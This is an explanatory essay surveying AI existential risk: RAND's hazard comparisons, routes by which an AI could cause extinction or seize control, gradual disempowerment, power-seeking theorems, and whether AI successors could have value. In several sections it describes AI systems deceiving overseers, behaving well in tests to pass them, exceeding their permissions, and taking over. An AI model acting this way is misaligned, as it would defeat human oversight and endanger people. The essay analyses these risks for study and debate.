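According to current physics, the affectable universe is finite, so consumption can't grow forever. The next table shows whether this limit removes the strange results. It applies Jones's model to an AI that would immediately raise everyone's consumption to the highest possible level. Without the AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year until it reached the same level. The figures are the largest one-off extinction risks worth taking.

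| Highest possible consumption, compared with today | Logarithmic utility | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 times | 46% | 7.1% |
| 3 × 10³³ times | 92% | 7.1% |
| No limit | Any risk below 100% | 7.1% |

The third row assumes that consumption could grow by the same factor as energy use would if people captured the output of every star within reach. Replacing infinity with this figure changes little. A society with logarithmic utility would still accept a 92% chance of extinction. When θ is 2, the answer barely depends on the limit.

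A ceiling on each person's yearly utility doesn't limit the number of people or years, however, so total utility can still become very large. Jones tries a much lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. With infinite consumption and θ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate, because the future at stake counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster forever, and at that discount rate the future becomes about 11 times as valuable.

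Limited room for people undermines that result. In a simpler example, Jones holds the number of births fixed instead. Doubling lifespans then only doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50%. If there were room for only a fixed number of people at a time, longer lives would mean fewer births, and total utility would stay the same. A planner who cared only about total utility would then have no reason to accept any risk for the sake of longer lives.

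Finite limits don't remove the philosophers' dilemma either. Suppose an action has a one in 10³⁰ chance of preventing extinction. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, the action saves a hundred-trillionth of a life on average. If 10⁴⁵ digital minds could live among the stars, it saves 10¹⁵ lives on average, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. Both futures are finite, but the analyst's choice between them determines whether the action is worth almost nothing or more than saving everyone now alive.

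The limit is also uncertain. If there is even a one in a billion chance that physics allows an unlimited future, and value has no ceiling, the expected value is infinite again. An analyst can avoid an infinite result by capping value, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or counting only people alive today. Even if only present people count, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $800 trillion at $10 million a life, several times the world's yearly output.

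## Could AI do as much harm as nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids?

In 2023, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The statement doesn't claim that an AI disaster would kill as many people as these dangers or unfold in the same way. Historians can estimate the deaths from Hiroshima and the 1918 influenza, but there is no such record for AI, so a comparison has to start from how each hazard kills people, who escapes, and what ends it.

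### RAND's assessment of six hazards

A 2022 law required the US government to assess dangers that could set back civilisation or end humanity. RAND, a research organisation, did this for the Department of Homeland Security. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

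They searched research databases for unclassified studies and summarised the findings. For each hazard they considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A count of deaths alone would miss a disaster that killed few people but left no working government. They mostly avoided multiplying probability by severity, because several of the hazards have hardly any record from which to estimate a probability. They had medium confidence in their understanding of how people would recover from a global catastrophe, and low confidence in their understanding of how one would lead to collapse or extinction.

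A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days or weeks. Billions more could then die, mainly of hunger, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Willis and colleagues still think extinction is unlikely. They estimate that burning every city of more than 10 million people would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, even in the worst case, whereas the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs put 750 million to 2.5 billion tonnes there. Covering all the world's land with lethal fallout would take about 60,000 one-megaton bombs, roughly five times the number of warheads that exist today, and most existing warheads are much smaller. However, a summary table in their assessment lists extinction among the possible results of nuclear war, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

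Pandemics have sometimes killed a larger share of humanity than any war. Willis and colleagues cite estimates that the plague of Justinian, which began in 541, killed a third or more of the world's people over two centuries, though some historians think the true figure was far lower. In its first few years, the plague may have killed 20% to 25% of people in the places it reached. The same share of 10 billion people would be 2 to 2.5 billion deaths. Modern medicine should keep the toll well below that, although modern travel would raise it. Even so, at least three-quarters of people would survive, with their farms and machinery intact.

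An asteroid about 30 metres across, enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth roughly once a century. One 300 metres across could devastate a country and hits about once in 100,000 years. An asteroid must be about 3 kilometres across to cause global devastation, and one that size hits about once in 10 million years. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, points out that some past cataclysms on Earth might have wiped people out if they had happened now. But an asteroid follows a predictable orbit and can't change course to avoid a spacecraft sent to deflect it.

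The table compares these hazards with a misaligned superintelligence, which doesn't exist. The entries on survival and recovery are judgements, since nobody has seen any of these disasters at full scale.

| Hazard | How many could die? | Would remote groups survive? | Could civilisation recover? | Does the hazard adapt? | Does it end by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions directly, billions through famine | Almost certainly | Probably, but perhaps very slowly | Only while people are still fighting | Yes, though the cold could last for years |
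| Natural pandemic | Up to a few billion | Yes | Yes, as after past plagues | By mutation, without a plan | Usually, as immunity spreads |
| Engineered pandemic | Possibly most people | Probably, if they isolate in time | Depends on how many survive | By mutation, unless its makers release another | Usually |
| Asteroid 3 km across | Possibly billions, mostly through lost harvests | Probably | Uncertain | No | Yes, though the skies could stay dark for years |
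| Misaligned superintelligence | Up to everyone | Only if it couldn't reach them or had no reason to | Only if people could disable it | Yes, by planning | Not necessarily |

### Why AI might differ in kind

Shelters, food stocks and seed banks are sensible preparations for a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, because a community with enough food can wait out several years of dim sunlight. They might fail against a superintelligence that treated survivors as an obstacle, since it could search for the shelters and interfere with attempts to rebuild.

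The case for treating AI as a separate class of risk therefore depends on its ability to act against survivors' refuges and their efforts to recover. The death toll in the first week matters much less to this case, and might well be lower in an AI disaster than in a nuclear war.

Willis and colleagues, by contrast, think AI can do harm only through something else, because it has no physical effect of its own as a bomb or a virus does. For instance, it might give a nuclear commander a false warning or help somebody design a pathogen. They compare it to petrol poured on a fire. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take over the world within 30 years, and they describe such scenarios as thought exercises.

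Having to act through other things limits AI less than it seems to, since a general also affects a distant battlefield only through people who follow orders. The objection about evidence is stronger, because no AI system has shown anything like the ability to hunt down survivors. That would take sensors, vehicles and fuel across the whole world, after the economy that supplies them had collapsed. The assessment dates from 2024, before any AI agent could break into a hardened test network, so its 30-year judgement should be reconsidered, although running mines and factories would still take far more ability than breaking into computers.

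The RAND report lists ways to prevent an AI disaster, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions or a pause in development, but none to limit the damage or recover from it. For supervolcanoes, it identifies no credible way to prevent an eruption but suggests several ways to help the survivors. It leaves out recovery from an AI disaster on the grounds that nobody knows what form the disaster would take. This seems hasty, because the report also says that making societies more resilient would help against many of the six hazards, possibly all of them. For example, a town that can run its water supply by hand would be better off after an AI-assisted cyberattack, whatever the details of the attack.

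### Three routes to extinction

In a second RAND study, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician directly examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count a disaster as extinction if it left any viable population alive.

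Nuclear weapons failed this test. The team considered a government that builds AI into its launch decisions, an AI that deceives the people who make those decisions, and an AI that gains unauthorised control of the weapons. Even if one of these led to the launch of every warhead in the world, the smoke and fallout would not kill everyone, because people are too widely scattered.

The team found disease harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team judged that engineered disease could in principle kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they saw the danger, and an AI would have to find another way to kill them. Vermeer calls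 this a plausible extinction threat in his article. In the study, however, the team could neither determine whether extinction was likely nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since people could move toward the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer writes that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but found AI's role unclear.

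They concluded that none of these disasters could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things to carry one out:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

Vermeer thinks that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

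Current AI is much closer to some of these than to others. Scientific American notes that developers have already seen models scheme and deceive. OpenAI was slow to notice its agent's break-in in Australia, though nothing in the public account suggests the agent was trying to hide. The models that broke into a simulated company network took a small step toward controlling physical systems. Operating without people looks much farther off. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and their chips come from a supply chain of thousands of companies. An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on people to supply all this would soon stop working. That protects people for now, but robots could eventually take over the maintenance, and an AI could wait until they did.

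The study is less convincing as a test of its own hypothesis. An uncertain scenario cannot refute the claim that AI is not *conclusively* a threat, and every scenario about future technology is uncertain. The team also judged the routes mainly one at a time, though they acknowledged that an attacker might combine them so that no single method would have to reach everyone. They also acknowledged that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

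Human extinction may not always require a deliberate attacker, even though three routes to it do. People have unintentionally driven many species extinct by clearing land. An automated industry that took over the world's farmland could do the same to people, though it would need far more physical power than any AI has today.

### Taking control without killing everyone

A month after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why a system much cleverer than the researchers would keep to the three methods they had thought of. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million people, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar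 way could cause extinction afterwards by any method, however slow.

The example leaves out some complications. The bombing came after four days of fighting in which more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. The Dutch also expected to live under occupation, and people who expected extermination would have less reason to surrender, although an AI would not have to reveal its plans. Foreign armies then freed the country five years later. This strengthens the Observatory's case, because if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to free it.

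One reader objected that the reply unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction, and that a critic should describe at least one strategy that would work. The answer was that control makes killing much easier, as past genocides have shown. This is true, but it doesn't explain how an AI would get control. The Observatory suggests that it could use propaganda, hack banks and hire helpers, but admits that all of this is speculative.

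RAND's criterion was narrow for another reason too. Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, even if nobody dies. An AI takeover, unlike an asteroid, could leave everyone alive but powerless. The number of deaths would then be a poor measure of the scale of the harm, which would depend on what the AI did next.

### Counting a disaster with two causes

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people. An analyst could count the deaths under AI, under pandemics, or under both. Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other hazards, so most of the deaths it might cause would appear under war, disease and climate change. AI could then look like a minor hazard even if it caused much of the danger from the others. Counting the deaths under both headings avoids this problem, but adding up the headings would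 then count those deaths twice.

There is no perfect way to divide a risk between causes that combine, because their contributions can add up to more than the total. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 2% with AI and would be 0.5% without it. AI is then responsible for 1.5 percentage points, because that much risk would disappear without AI. But all 2 points would disappear if nobody could engineer viruses, so the two contributions add up to 3.5 points. Epidemiologists face the same problem with people who get lung cancer after both smoking and working with asbestos, since avoiding either might have prevented the disease.

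Labelling a pandemic an AI disaster also affects how bad people expect it to be. A virus designed with AI still behaves like a virus. The pandemic would have the features that set AI apart only if an AI system kept acting after the virus was released, for example by sabotaging vaccine research. Counting every AI-assisted pandemic as an AI disaster, and then describing the total as the risk from AI systems that resist human countermeasures, greatly exaggerates that risk.

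AI could also reduce other dangers, by speeding up vaccine development or improving the search for asteroids. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend looking at net risk, which is the risk AI adds minus the risk it removes. If AI added 1.5 percentage points to the risk of an engineered pandemic but better vaccines removed 1 point from the risk of a natural one, its net contribution would be half a point. Someone deciding what to fund only needs to estimate how much a measure would reduce the total danger, without classifying each disaster as an AI risk or another kind. For example, better disease surveillance would help whether or not a virus's designer had used AI.

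Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include disasters short of extinction. Two people can therefore give the same number while worrying about very different events.

### Sudden takeover and slow loss of influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Decisive* risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligence overpowers humanity in an abrupt, recognisable event. *Accumulative* risk comes from smaller harms that build up and make one another worse. Fake videos might weaken trust in the news, cyberattacks might make power supplies unreliable, and automation might destabilise the economy. None of these would be an existential catastrophe alone, but together they might leave society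 so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

Individual harms of this type have precedents. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost one American firm, Knight Capital, $440 million in a day. Willis and colleagues use this to illustrate how AI might damage financial markets faster than people could react. They think that whether such disruptions grow into a global catastrophe would depend more on how weak and interconnected the affected systems already were than on any revolutionary power of AI. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk works in much the same way. But Knight Capital's losses didn't bring down the financial system, so the example is better evidence that software can do sudden damage than that such damage can grow into a global catastrophe.

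*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how AI could do harm on this scale slowly, without a final shock. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI did the work, produced the revenue and ran the army, that need would shrink, and strikes or refusals to fight would be less effective. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. Each step in replacing people could seem sensible to those taking it, since a company that kept humans in charge of every decision might lose to one that didn't. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another. For example, companies with few human workers might lobby for laws that made human workers matter even less.

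A disaster like this would differ greatly from the others in the table. It might kill nobody at first, and remote communities would survive but have no say in what happened elsewhere. The disaster would adapt through competition, without anyone planning it, and would have no obvious stopping point.

Norway is a counterexample, because it has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their political rights before governments stop needing their citizens. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI isn't an existential catastrophe if people can still take them back, so anyone who claims it would be one has to explain why people would lose every realistic way of doing so. Kulveit and his co-authors explain why people might be slow to reclaim control, but it is less clear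 that people never could.

### How many safeguards have to fail?

Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step from an AI failure to an existential outcome. For a sudden disaster, they list five steps after the initial failure or misuse: serious effects occur in the real world, those effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe, and it does not recover.

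If each of these five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the initial failure has about a 3% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. If each step has a 90% chance, that rises to 59%. A long chain therefore makes disaster unlikely, as sceptics often argue, only if the later steps remain doubtful after the earlier ones have happened.

AI might differ most from an asteroid in how much we can infer about recovery from a failure to stop the threat. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, we learn almost nothing about whether the survivors will be able to farm. But if an AI system has defeated every attempt to stop it, it can probably obstruct recovery as well. A seemingly long chain of failures may therefore depend only on how much more capable the system is than the people opposing it.

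Sienicki and Sienicki describe this comparison as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor and stop. They say the two have no common unit, so the gap isn't a measured quantity. It might already be dangerous even if it stays constant, or still leave an adequate margin of safety as it grows. They also note that a limited system could be hard to control if enough people used it for important decisions, so the danger could arise before superintelligence.

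### Would an AI seek power?

An AI would need a reason to fight back. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, since a system is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody can switch it off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of this idea. In a simple illustration, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent will choose the second door three times out of four. Being switched off is like the first door, because it leaves few possibilities open.

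Thorstad, who has also criticised the usual estimates of astronomical stakes, argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face serious challenges. Some difficulties appear even in the example of the doors, which treats every goal as equally likely. Developers train AI systems toward particular kinds of behaviour, and a system trained to stop when asked might choose the first door every time. Keeping options open is also very different from disempowering humanity. A chess program chooses moves that keep its pieces mobile, but it does nothing to stop people from unplugging the computer.

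People who worry about power-seeking can reply that training may not produce the goals developers intend, and that a capable planner could discover that power is useful whatever its goals were. This makes the danger conditional. Sienicki and Sienicki write that more resources *could* become useful to an AI system, but that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped. The most relevant evidence will come from how trained systems behave. The Australian break-in is a worrying sign that systems may exceed their permissions to complete a task, but there is no report that the agent tried to keep its access or prevent a shutdown.

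### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that greater intelligence would so easily bring greater power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone let it run a hospital or a power station, and one that followed instructions in absurdly literal and harmful ways would fail those early trials. They would rather make society resilient than rely on any model behaving well, because ordinary defences such as cybersecurity and disease surveillance work against many kinds of attacker.

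If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI would find it very hard to gain the control over physical systems that RAND's team thought extinction would require. There are two main reasons to doubt their argument. First, a deceptive system might behave well in early trials to pass them, and some models can already tell a test from real use. Second, a system that can break into networks doesn't have to wait for permission. Their argument is therefore more reassuring about clumsy machines than about ones that are both capable and deceptive.

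In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. Their view is therefore closer to that of the people they disagree with than the word "normal" suggests. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a sudden jump in ability could outpace the slow process of putting AI to use.

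Slow adoption makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it doesn't remove the risk of gradual disempowerment, which would happen through this kind of adoption. A slow pace would give people time to notice this and to insist on being able to reverse each step. Astronomers might also spot an asteroid years before it reached the Earth, but nobody would profit from letting it hit, whereas companies and governments will often gain from handing one more decision to AI.

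## Could the worst AI outcome be better or worse than extinction from another cause?

The future after human extinction could differ enormously in value depending on what caused the extinction. If an asteroid killed everyone, Earth might have no civilisation for hundreds of millions of years. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, the AI would still be there, and it might go on building things and spreading to other stars.

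Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defines extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, so whether an AI takeover counts as extinction depends partly on whether the AI is a morally valuable successor. People can also survive while most of their future is lost. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which a superintelligence takes all power from people but conserves them as a species, as people have done with giant pandas.

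### Taking the place of other life

If a pandemic killed every person but spared other mammals, another species or aliens might eventually take humanity's place. An AI that spread from Earth would prevent another species from doing so and would compete with any aliens.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, we can value everything within reach at 100 units if somebody uses it well, and put the chance of a new species and the chance of aliens at one half each, in line with MacAskill's guesses. We also follow Forethought in assuming that aliens would use resources about as well as humans would, and that two civilisations that meet would evenly split the resources both could have reached.

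- If people survive, they and any aliens use everything well, for a total of 100.
- If the pandemic kills everyone, a new species takes our place half the time, which again gives 100. The other half of the time only aliens could fill the gap, which gives 50 on average. The overall average is 75.
- If a valueless AI takes over and spreads, the only value comes from aliens, who turn up half the time and get half of what is there. The average is 25.

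Preventing the pandemic is therefore worth 25 units, and preventing the takeover is worth 75, three times as much. If there are no aliens within reach, the two figures become 50 and 100.

The gap depends on whether the AI spreads and on what aliens are like. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave the Earth much as the pandemic would, provided other animals survived. If most alien civilisations lose control to valueless machines of their own, an AI from Earth would displace very little of value, and if they are cruel, displacing them might be good. Nobody has any evidence about what aliens are like, so assuming they would do about as well as us only reflects our ignorance.

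### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An AI that filled the universe with suffering would be much worse than one that left it empty of value. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", relative to the suffering we should otherwise expect in the future. They give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. According to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* uses a slightly different test, which requires the total amount of suffering to be astronomical and on an unprecedented scale.

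An AI might cause suffering simply because it doesn't care either way. Althaus and Gloor suggest that a misaligned AI could build fleets of worker robots, or simulate the history of the Earth for research, and that some of the minds involved might be capable of suffering. An AI with no concern for them would accept their suffering for even a slight benefit to its goal. They compare this to natural selection, which produced vast numbers of suffering animals without aiming to. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* calls such cases incidental and distinguishes them from deliberate harm. An AI might do deliberate harm if, for example, it threatened to create suffering minds to extort a compassionate rival, and it might sometimes carry out the threat.

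Althaus and Gloor accept that all of this is speculative, but they answer that only one of many possible routes has to happen. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one. But the routes they describe are far from independent, because most of them require software or robots to have experiences. If machines can't feel anything, most of the routes are impossible. Even if machines can feel, an advanced AI might find that workers without feelings do the job just as well.

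A process that creates suffering by accident could also create happiness by accident. Althaus and Gloor concede this in a footnote and give two replies. First, people who care somewhat more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness should still expect the bad to outweigh the good. Second, the things people value most, such as a life with friendships and projects, are complicated, so they are less likely than pain to arise by accident. The second reply won't persuade someone who thinks simple pleasure is good in itself, since it may be as easy to produce as simple pain.

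People could cause the suffering themselves. If AI let a dictator rule permanently, by copying the regime's goals and enforcing its orders, the value of the future would depend on what the dictator wanted. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this value could fall anywhere between the worst and the best possible. Such a regime would be worse than extinction only if the lives in it were bad enough, on balance, that it would be better if nobody lived them. A regime that was unjust or wasted most of humanity's potential would not necessarily be worse than extinction.

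A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the same argument, doubts that this would happen on a large scale, arguing that people whose lives are worse than nothing would choose to die if they could. The reader makes an exception for suffering created as a threat, but there are other large exceptions. Farm animals can't choose to end their lives, and *No Easy Eutopia* counts tens of billions of them living in misery every year. A digital mind also couldn't delete itself if its owner kept the file.

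How much a small chance of such a future matters depends on how someone weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of one with as much suffering as the good one has happiness. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight values this at 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of a guaranteed good future. Someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering gets 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, and should slightly prefer extinction. Althaus and Gloor call this ratio of happiness to suffering a person's exchange rate. They report that some effective altruists expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering, and they consider that far too confident.

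Even people who give suffering much more weight than happiness rarely conclude that they should welcome extinction. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space settlement to increase total suffering, but advises against opposing other people's dreams of it and would rather try to make an intergalactic future go well if it happens.

### Could AI successors be worth having?

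A misaligned AI has goals that its makers would reject, but those goals need not be worthless. An AI that perfectly obeyed a sadist could do more harm than a kind one that disobeyed its makers. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people stereotype such systems as a "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It suggests that this stereotype is a large part of why many effective altruists assume that a future run by unaligned AI would have almost no value. Today's AI systems learn mainly from human writing, so one that escaped control might still be curious or care about fairness.

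Whether such a future would be good depends first on whether anything in it is conscious. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a breakdown of arguments about AI risk, includes two speakers' argument that value may depend on consciousness, in which case a world without it would be worth nothing. An AI could be powerful without being conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Knowing that an AI had defeated humanity would therefore be little help in judging whether it could enjoy anything afterwards.

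The AI would also need good enough values, or at least projects with some value. *Against Coercion* (2026) offers some hope of this. If moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, a sufficiently capable AI has a decent chance of discovering them, and it might then be morally obliged to disobey people whose instructions conflicted with them. But an AI could also learn what is good and ignore it, or take care never to learn it, as *Beyond Existential Risk* says a human dictator might.

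In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote about when an unaligned AI might still be morally valuable, and noted that many people feel humanity should welcome its AI descendants no matter what they do with the future. Few people would go that far on reflection, but people disagree sharply about how much of humanity a good future has to preserve. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, in which great futures have recognisably human values, with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", in which great futures may be radically different from anything human. The economist Tyler Cowen once told the philosopher Peter Singer that he knew of no utilitarian who would side with aliens against humanity, even if the aliens would be happier on Earth than people are. Singer replied that he was such a utilitarian.

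Singer was talking about which side to take in a war, which is different from starting one. Even if the successors had wonderful lives, a takeover that killed eight billion people would wrong every person it killed. Anyone who hopes for worthy successors could also wait, because if people stayed in control, they could create such beings later, with a better understanding of consciousness and without killing anyone.

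But human control doesn't guarantee that AI systems with feelings would be treated well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a similar problem for a whole society. If people own digital minds, enormous numbers of them could have much worse lives than they otherwise might. If digital minds get full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters and take control of society.

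### If some people are spared

A superintelligence might also leave some people alive, even if it had only a faint preference for doing so, because it could give up very little by sparing them. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so an AI that could build in space would lose only half a billionth of the sun's output by letting sunlight reach the Earth.

But the AI would have to have that preference, and until it could build in space, sparing people would take more resources and carry more risk. An AI that wanted to study people or bargain with them might keep them alive but treat them terribly.

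Being spared could matter more to people alive today than anything else about the takeover. It would matter very little to someone who adds up all the happiness that could ever exist, because the 10¹⁶ lives that might fit on Earth are a hundred-trillionth of Bostrom's cautious estimate for a settled supercluster.

### Ranking the outcomes

The table ranks four outcomes from best (1) to worst (4) on three simplified moral views. It assumes that everyone alive today dies in the first three outcomes, and that the victims in the last one include people. "Earth without civilisation" means people die out and wild animals survive.

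| Outcome | Add up happiness, subtract suffering | Minimise suffering | Count only human lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable AI civilisation | 1 | 3 | Tied for 1 |
| Earth without civilisation | 2 | 2 | Tied for 1 |
| Valueless AI civilisation | 3 | 1 | Tied for 1 |
| Lasting mass suffering | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first column, an Earth without civilisation is better than a valueless AI only because another species or aliens might make good use of what people left behind. If no one else would ever have used it, the two outcomes are about equal.

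The second column puts the valueless AI first because it would leave nobody to suffer. It would end the suffering of wild animals on Earth and occupy places where other suffering creatures might have lived. Many people would take this ranking as a reason to reject the view. A valuable civilisation comes third because even a very happy one would probably contain some suffering. In the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one contributor estimates that our solar system could hold more than a billion times as many digital beings as there are wild animals. If one in a million of those beings suffered, the sufferers would outnumber today's wild animals by more than a thousand to one.

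The view in the third column makes no distinction between the first three outcomes, so someone who holds it has no reason to fear an AI takeover more than an equally deadly asteroid, except that a takeover might cause mass suffering.

Nobody could choose which kind of AI civilisation a takeover would produce, so it is better to compare extinction with a gamble over the possible outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has an 80% chance of leading to a valueless civilisation, a 15% chance of a valuable one and a 5% chance of mass suffering. The takeover is then worse than extinction from another cause if the suffering would be more than three times as bad as the valuable civilisation would be good, leaving aside the takeover's effects on other life.

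Measures against extinction may make astronomical suffering more likely, and vice versa, which is partly why Knutsson (2025) considers the two together in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which could help humanity survive a catastrophe but might lead to a worse future if the people who rebuilt had crueller values or fell into a more dangerous arms race.

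### Surviving and still missing most of the value

People could avoid all of these disasters and still end up with a future far worse than it might have been. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that this problem may be bigger than the risk of catastrophe. He expresses the expected value of the future as S × F. *Surviving*, S, is the probability of avoiding a future with roughly zero value, so a takeover by a valueless AI counts as failing to survive even if people are still alive. *Flourishing*, F, is the value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

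In MacAskill's illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of its potential. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

F might be so low because, as *No Easy Eutopia* suggests, the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as how well society treats digital minds and how it uses the resources of space. A very low score on any one factor then makes the whole value low. In a simple version with five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. About one future in a thousand reaches 0.48, roughly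 15 times the average.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model can't produce a future worse than nothing. If just one factor changed, so that the score for digital minds could be anywhere between −1 and 1 because their lives might be terrible, the average value of the future would drop to exactly zero. Survival would then be no better than extinction on average, and making the future better would be the only thing worth doing. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

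Most surviving futures could be pleasant even if F is low. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, with almost no war or animal suffering. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, this utopia would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because it leaves nearly all of the reachable galaxies unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if the utopia is less than half as good as the best feasible future, people should give it up for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction.

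Most people would refuse that gamble, which suggests that they don't value the future in this way. They might think value has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia comes close to it. *No Easy Eutopia* replies that most views with a limit are still demanding. For instance, if the limits on good and bad things apply separately, then on one natural version, using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends would keep a vast civilisation from being even half as good as it could be. This result seems at least as much an objection to this way of adding up value as a reason to expect a disappointing future.

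People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse note that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for designs that fly. The future could similarly be very good if enough powerful people tried to find out what was best and acted on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen.

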